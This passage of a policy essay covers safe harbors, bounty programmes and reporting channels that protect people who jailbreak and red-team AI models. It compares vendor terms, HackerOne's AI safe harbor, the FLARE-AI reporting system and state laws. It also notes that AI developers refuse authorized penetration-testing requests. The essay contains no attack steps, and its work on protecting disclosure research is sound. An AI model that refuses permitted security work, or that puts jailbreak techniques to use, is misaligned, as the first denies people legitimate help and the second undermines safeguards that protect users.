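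If the vendor promised not to sue or suspend researchers who report privately first, a private report would be worth $5,000 to the researcher, and immediate publication would still be worth only $3,000. She would then choose the private report without any new punishment for publishing. The promise has to exclude researchers who publish immediately. If it covered them too, immediate publication would be worth $10,000 and she would still prefer it.

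The threat of losing a bounty is a useful deterrent to publishing before the agreed date. Liability for damage caused by releasing a working attack without warning is also useful, as long as the rule does not punish people who publish a general description after a reasonable wait. A temporary duty to keep an unfixed technique secret can also deter premature disclosure, by employees as well as outsiders.

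Automatic account bans are much less useful for this purpose because they usually penalize the testing, before the researcher has decided how to disclose anything. They may stop real attackers, but a researcher who loses her account has less reason to cooperate with the vendor afterwards. Broad contractual bans on bypassing safeguards have a similar effect. Threatening legal action over a private report is worse, since it punishes the behaviour that vendors say they want. Dismissing an employee for confidentially warning a trustworthy evaluator does the same inside a company.

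The wait before publication is harder to classify because it reduces the researcher's lead over competitors but also protects users while the vendor works on a repair. After the repair, further delay hurts the researcher just as much and protects almost nobody.

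## Safe harbors, reporting channels and laws that protect disclosure

An AI company can promise not to sue or suspend good-faith testers, and lawmakers can make parts of that promise binding. Reporting systems can help people warn several vendors faster or report a flaw anonymously. Most of these protections were designed for software security, so they often cover jailbreaks and biased answers poorly.

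### The 2024 safe-harbor proposal

The best-known proposal for protecting AI testers is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which Longpre and colleagues published in March 2024. They reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, and found that the terms of service generally banned the jailbreaks and similar tests that safety researchers rely on. Cohere was an exception, allowing adversarial testing as long as the tester immediately reported any output that broke its rules.

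OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had promised not to sue some researchers, mainly those doing conventional security work. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its promise in January 2024 to "academic model safety research", but left the limits unclear. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The paper found an appeals process for suspended users only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, though Anthropic now has one too.

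The team also collected researchers' experiences. It knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often, but it withheld most details to protect the people involved. Suspensions without refunds could cost researchers hundreds of dollars, and blocks on payment cards and email addresses made it harder to open new accounts.

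Other effects were less visible. Some researchers waited for someone else to try a type of test first. Some shared their findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish. Others had a reason to study milder problems, such as text instead of disturbing images. There was also a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its research programmes.

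Longpre and coauthors gathered these accounts through informal discussions with each other and their colleagues. They acknowledge that this left out people who had decided not to test AI systems, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. But they were also campaigning for a safe harbor, and Midjourney had banned one of them, the artist Reid Southen, so they may have noticed bad experiences more than good ones. They did concede that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. The policy review is stronger evidence than the anecdotes because anyone could check it against the companies' published terms, although some of those terms have since changed.

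### What the two safe harbors would promise

Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a company would neither threaten nor bring legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its vulnerability disclosure policy. It would make four more specific commitments:

- It would not bring a copyright claim under section 1201 for getting round its technical protections. The Copyright Office's 2024 ruling has since made such claims unlikely to succeed against ordinary prompting.
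- It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws.
- It would waive any terms of service that forbid the testing, but only for the purposes of the research.
- If someone else took the researcher to court, it would make known that she had acted in good faith.

The waiver is probably the most useful commitment for people who test jailbreaks, because breach of contract is the easiest claim for a vendor to bring against them.

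The proposal's most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Otherwise, a company that disliked a report could decide afterwards that its author had acted in bad faith, and the promise would do little to protect her when she needed it. Under the proposal, she could defend her conduct in court.

Under the technical safe harbor, a company would promise to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts that researchers use in good faith. It would not restrict a study on the grounds that the results might hurt the company's interests. It would also run an access programme with independent and timely review, offer a transparent appeals process and restore any account it had wrongly penalized. A promise of "reasonable efforts" is understandably weaker than the promise not to sue, because a company controls whether it files a lawsuit but can't guarantee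 that an automated classifier will never flag the wrong person.

In return, researchers would test only systems within scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they saw someone else's data, they would have to stop immediately, report it and delete their copies. Both safe harbors would cover any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, so a jailbreak or a hateful answer would count as well as a data leak.

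### Identifying researchers before or after a suspension

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways for a company to recognize good-faith testers. The first is to let universities and nonprofits vouch for them. Each organization would receive its own API keys, choose which researchers could use them and take responsibility for any misuse. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, could help select the organizations. Meta has similarly used the University of Michigan as an intermediary to give researchers access to social media data.

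Alternatively, researchers could register their plans with the company. A researcher would give her name, API key, institution and timetable, and list the forbidden topics she expected to cover. If the company's systems later flagged her account, staff would look for her registration and could suspend the account if they found none. Otherwise, they would check that they recognized her institution, that the flagged prompts matched her plan and that she hadn't published a flaw without giving notice. If they still had doubts, they could suspend the account and explain why to her supervisor. She could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within a set time, such as 30 days.

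Registration would have helped researchers whose accounts triggered an automated safeguard by mistake. But a 30-day appeal would use up a third of the usual 90-day wait before publication. Researchers would also have to tell the company in advance which weaknesses they were looking for. Hobbyists would benefit little from a system that depends on recognized institutions, though companies could include more of them by also accepting a record of valid bug reports.

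### What leading vendors promise now

Among the largest vendors, protection in late 2026 still depends heavily on the type of flaw and on the programme a researcher uses.

| Programme | Scope | Who judges good faith | Protection from suspension | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's main bug bounty | Security flaws in its infrastructure and code; jailbreaks excluded | Anthropic alone | None stated | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
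| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats | Anthropic, which also selects participants | Separate model access for authorized tests | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber-jailbreak channel | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with hacking | Unclear | None announced | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
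| OpenAI's bounties | Security flaws and some safety problems, such as hijacked agents; jailbreaks only in special campaigns | Unclear | No general promise known, but users can appeal | Allowed in the security bounty; the biology bounty requires secrecy |
| Google's AI bounty | Security flaws, including some prompt attacks; harmful content goes to other channels | Unclear | No general promise known | Allowed |

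Anthropic's main bounty is the easiest to assess because its terms are detailed. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against anyone who follows the rules in good faith. Anthropic alone decides who has done so ("in our sole determination"), a power that Longpre and colleagues criticized in 2024. The company aims to acknowledge reports within three business days.

Under the same terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. A researcher who never heard back would have to choose between staying silent and breaking the policy that protects her from a lawsuit. A default publication date, such as 90 days after the report, would solve this problem. Anthropic also promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies, which helps when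 several models share a weakness.

As with Anthropic's 2025 policy, it is doubtful whether the promise not to sue covers jailbreak testing. Researchers can report universal jailbreaks involving biological threats through a form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, without first joining the paid programme.

Anthropic gives participants in the biology bounty separate model access, which is close to a technical safe harbor. In exchange, they accept the strictest limits on publication. Such limits would be hard to justify for testing whether a chatbot gives biased career advice.

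Anthropic opened a channel for hacking-related jailbreaks on HackerOne around July 1, 2026. Its publication terms are considerably better than the biology bounty's because researchers only have to agree on the timing with Anthropic, but it still needs a deadline in case they can't agree.

Honest participants will tend to trigger Fable 5's classifiers, but Anthropic did not promise in its announcement to protect their accounts. Anthropic also excluded techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, because it doesn't consider them a cybersecurity risk.

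Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program for fewer restrictions. Approved users may do independent bug-bounty research and coordinated disclosure, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*. In most cases they must let Anthropic retain their data, which may worry someone investigating an unfixed flaw in another company's product.

OpenAI also invites outside specialists to test its models. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI vets these specialists and chooses their projects, and some may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Invited testers can find serious flaws before a release, but they can't replace researchers who choose what to investigate.

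### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that its customers can adopt. An adopter promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to take no legal action over it and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. It also promises to support the researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorized research. These commitments closely resemble the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but they do not include a specific promise to keep researchers' accounts open.

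HackerOne introduced its Gold Standard Safe Harbor for conventional security research in 2022. In its customer guidance, the company explains that the new version covers tests of a model's behaviour, including tests for unintended outputs and ways around its safeguards. This removes much of the doubt about whether a jailbreak counts as a security flaw.

The guidance also addresses companies that act as the sole judge of a researcher's good faith. The company and the researcher should try to agree, and should consult established best practice if they can't. A company may not withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. A researcher would still have to go to court if the company ignored these rules, but she would have a much better argument than under a policy that gives the company sole discretion.

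Adopting the safe harbor does not change which systems a company opens to testing. A company could display HackerOne's badge while leaving its main chatbot out of scope, so researchers need to check the scope as well as the badge. They should also check the rules on publication, because under HackerOne's terms for researchers, a company's programme policy overrides the platform's general disclosure guidelines.

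It is unclear how many companies have adopted the AI safe harbor. Companies have to choose it, whereas new programmes get the Gold Standard automatically. HackerOne named no adopters in its January announcement and listed Anthropic, General Motors and other organizations only as customers. Anthropic's disclosure programme on the platform, now closed, had the Gold Standard, according to Anthropic's page there. It is unclear whether Anthropic has adopted the AI version.

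A company's promise cannot bind anyone else. Suppose a bank adopts HackerOne's safe harbor for a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model. The bank can promise not to sue, but the model's developer could still close the researcher's account or claim that she broke its terms. This is presumably why HackerOne limits the safe harbor to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. GitHub warns researchers that its safe harbor cannot bind third parties, though it promises not to report good-faith violations to the police.

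Prosecutors can bring a case without a vendor's consent. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy protects good-faith security research, but Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A vendor's safe harbor can still help in a criminal case, because a prosecutor will find it hard to prove that the researcher's access was unauthorized if the vendor has publicly authorized the tests. It doesn't help with offences that don't depend on authorization, such as possessing child sexual abuse images.

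### Anonymous reports and reports to several vendors

A promise of legal protection does little for researchers who don't know where to send a report. In their work on FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Of the 12 reporting systems they reviewed, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organizations. The three that accepted anonymous reports were Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's.

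The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025, before finishing its own system. Nine worked for AI developers and 14 were academics. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while the organizations that receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. A developer may need to know, for example, which version of a model someone used, whether they reached it through a website or another company's product, and where they were located.

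FLARE-AI is meant to satisfy both groups by asking only questions that fit the case. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. Other reporters need to complete only six fields but can fill in up to 30.

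The reporter also selects the affected models. FLARE-AI then suggests which developers, coordinators and incident databases to notify, and she chooses among them. FLARE-AI puts the report into a standard machine-readable format and sends it to the recipients through their APIs or official email addresses. Someone who found a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models could notify all five with one submission. The reporter can also download the report and send it herself. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers.

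The main benefit is that reporters save time. Warning several vendors should also make it less likely that one company fixes a shared flaw while its competitors never hear about it. But a report that reaches more people is more likely to leak, so a reporter who has found a dangerous technique might do better to send a general warning first, then share the details only with vendors that confirm they are affected.

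Several organizations have committed to receiving FLARE-AI reports, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design. This support does not guarantee that the organizations will fix flaws faster or treat reporters better. The FLARE-AI team had early feedback from users but had not yet measured whether the system increased the number of useful reports.

Anonymity gives weaker protection to people who report AI flaws than to people who report flaws in software they test on their own computers. A vendor that receives the exact prompts behind a jailbreak may be able to search its logs and find the account that sent them. An anonymous reporter can reduce this risk by describing the pattern instead of quoting her prompts, but the vendor may then struggle to reproduce the flaw. She also gives up public credit and usually payment. A reporter who is willing to give her name to one trusted organization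 may be better off using an intermediary such as CERT/CC.

### State laws on frontier AI

State legislatures have recently focused more on AI developers than on the people who test their systems. In August 2026, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined measures in seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They require large developers to publish safety frameworks, reduce catastrophic risks and report incidents, and in some states to undergo audits. Under the New York law and the Massachusetts bill, a large developer is one with at least about $500 million in annual revenue.

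Disclose.io found that none of the ten measures created an offence or liability for researchers. The measures also contained no safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an advanced AI model. California's law gives whistleblower protection to some employees but not to outsiders.

The laws and bills could harm research indirectly. They generally require developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks involving their models. Disclose.io infers that a developer with this duty has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request about hacking, even if it comes from someone testing a system with the owner's permission. Refusing does the developer little harm, whereas helping a real attacker could be disastrous.

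Whether the measures cover security testing depends on how they define the risk. Michigan's bill covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", so on its face it does not distinguish a criminal from a hired tester. California, Illinois and New York instead focus on attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That excludes most research in which a person directs the model, but it may still cover an AI agent that a security firm leaves to test a hospital's network overnight.

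Connecticut's law deals with this case best. According to Disclose.io, it defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs a system or its data. Under this definition, the overnight agent is not carrying out a cyberattack if the hospital has agreed to the test. But the definition does not require an AI developer to help the security firm. A safe harbor could forbid the developer from treating an authorized test as misuse.

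All these laws concern disasters, and ordinary security research falls far below their thresholds for deaths or damage. Disclose.io replies that developers preemptively restrict any capability that could in theory contribute to a disaster.

State law may contribute to AI companies' refusals to help with hacking, but it is probably not the main reason. As Disclose.io acknowledges, companies were already refusing such requests before legislators drafted these bills. When Anthropic explained Fable 5's safeguards in July 2026, it listed penetration testing, red teaming and bug-bounty work among the activities it expected to block until it could limit access to people it trusted. It cited the potential for harm, not state law, and it had just spent weeks negotiating with the federal government over a jailbreak. Copying Connecticut's definition would remove one excuse for refusing authorized work,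 but companies would still need a way to check who had permission.

### The federal clearinghouse

In July 2026 the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) run it with critical infrastructure companies and open-source software groups. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, the clearinghouse uses advanced AI models to coordinate vulnerability scans, confirm the findings, decide which flaws to fix first and help distribute patches.

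Gold Eagle could speed up coordinated disclosure by keeping several organizations from scanning the same software and by directing repairs to the most dangerous flaws. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that companies take part voluntarily. In a July post listed on Luta Security's *Insights* page, Katie Moussouris of that company asked whether Gold Eagle would fix the gaps in the repair process that recent incidents had exposed.

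The clearinghouse does much less for people who find flaws in AI models. The White House described a system that uses AI to find vulnerabilities in other software, and announced no protection for researchers. According to McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*, the clearinghouse was not open to the public at launch, and it was unclear whether only the government and critical infrastructure operators could use it. An independent researcher who finds a flaw in an AI model is still better off reporting it to the vendor, CERT/CC or CISA.

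The clearinghouse also comes from Executive Order 14409, which made illegal access using AI a priority for prosecutors. Since the order expanded official work on vulnerabilities, it would have been a good opportunity to reassure the outsiders who find many of them.

### Which protection removes which cost

A researcher who fears a lawsuit needs different protection from one who fears losing her account, and an employee may need neither. The table shows what each measure can realistically do.

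| Protection | Cost it removes or reduces | Main costs it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's legal safe harbor | A lawsuit by that vendor | Suspension, claims by other companies, prosecution |
| Technical safe harbor | Losing access because of good-faith tests | Lawsuits, and lost time if an appeal is slow |
| Separate access for approved testers | Mistaken suspensions during approved tests | Limits on publication and on who can take part |
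| Anonymous reporting | Retaliation by a vendor that can't identify the reporter | Identification through logs; loss of credit and payment |
| FLARE-AI | Time spent finding and completing several forms | Legal risk, suspension and the wait before publication |
| Research exemption in criminal law, such as Portugal's | Prosecution in that country | Civil suits, suspension and foreign law |
| Whistleblower law | Dismissal for reporting certain dangers to approved recipients | Most reports to outside evaluators |
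| Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack | One legal reason for a vendor to refuse authorized security work | The vendor's other reasons for refusing |

Protections for researchers can also create difficulties for vendors, because more people will find and publish flaws. None of the measures in the table compensates a company that loses customers by disclosing its own flaw. FLARE-AI may help slightly, since a report that reaches every affected vendor makes it harder for a competitor to pretend that only one product has the flaw.

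### Attackers who pose as researchers

Vendors may worry that a safe harbor would protect anyone who claims to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what people do rather than who they say they are. Someone who steals data, harms users or publishes a dangerous technique without notice loses the protection. The company can decide this afterward, when it has evidence of the person's conduct, and illegal acts remain illegal.

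This reply is convincing for the legal safe harbor, because a criminal already willing to break the law gains little from a vendor's promise not to sue people who obey the law. It is less convincing for the technical safe harbor, because an attacker who keeps his account for another day may get what he wants before anyone checks his story. Closing his account afterwards doesn't help much if he has already obtained instructions for a biological weapon.

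Registration reduces this problem but does not remove it. A vendor could let registered users keep their accounts during a review. In the earlier invented example, a classifier flags 99 attackers and 999 innocent users. If 600 of the innocent users had registered through a recognized institution and three attackers had registered with false papers, this policy would spare 600 people a mistaken suspension and give three attackers extra time. The other 399 innocent users, many of them probably hobbyists, would still lose access at once.

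Whether this is a good exchange depends on what the three attackers could do with the extra time. If the subject is bias, insults or false medical claims, they could do little that they couldn't do with another account. If it is biological weapons or advanced hacking, even one attacker might be too many, so vendors have good reason to approve testers in advance and give them separate access. A vendor could therefore offer a broad technical safe harbor for most subjects and a stricter one for the few that could cause mass harm.

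A safe harbor that protects testers from every claim could also leave victims without a remedy. If a careless tester's agent deleted a customer's files, the customer would bear the loss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends targeted safe harbors that avoid such a "liability gap" and apply only to people who follow established best practice. Under the 2024 proposal, the vendor gives up only its own claims, which largely meets this concern. Lawmakers who write a broader exemption would need to preserve the customer's right to compensation.

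Longpre and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that counterarguments needed more attention and that nobody had measured the effect of safe harbors on misuse. Vendors are best placed to measure this effect, because they can check how often people who claimed to be researchers turned out to be attackers.

### Promises that companies can withdraw

A company may withdraw a voluntary promise when a researcher needs it most, for example after a change of management or an embarrassing report. Anthropic reserves the right to change its disclosure policy at any time. Vulnerabilities already reported stay under the old rules, but this doesn't protect someone who is halfway through a study and has reported nothing yet.

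A safe harbor may still protect earlier research after a vendor withdraws it. A vendor that authorized a test at the time would have difficulty arguing later that the access was unauthorized. American courts also sometimes enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a formal contract. It therefore helps researchers to save a dated copy of the policy before they start. A company that has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor also can't switch it off without going through HackerOne's staff.

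A law would be harder to withdraw, and it could bind prosecutors and other companies as well as the vendor. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre complained that Congress encouraged protection for security research but not for AI safety research. The state measures that disclose.io reviewed two years later did not fill that gap. But legislation takes years to pass and may come with narrow conditions, such as Portugal's limits on researchers' earnings.

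Vendors could make their promises more dependable without waiting for a law. They could guarantee that the rules in force when a test begins will apply until the researcher has published, as long as she finishes within, say, a year. This would put almost no burden on an honest vendor, and a student could plan a thesis without worrying that the policy might change before she had anything to report.
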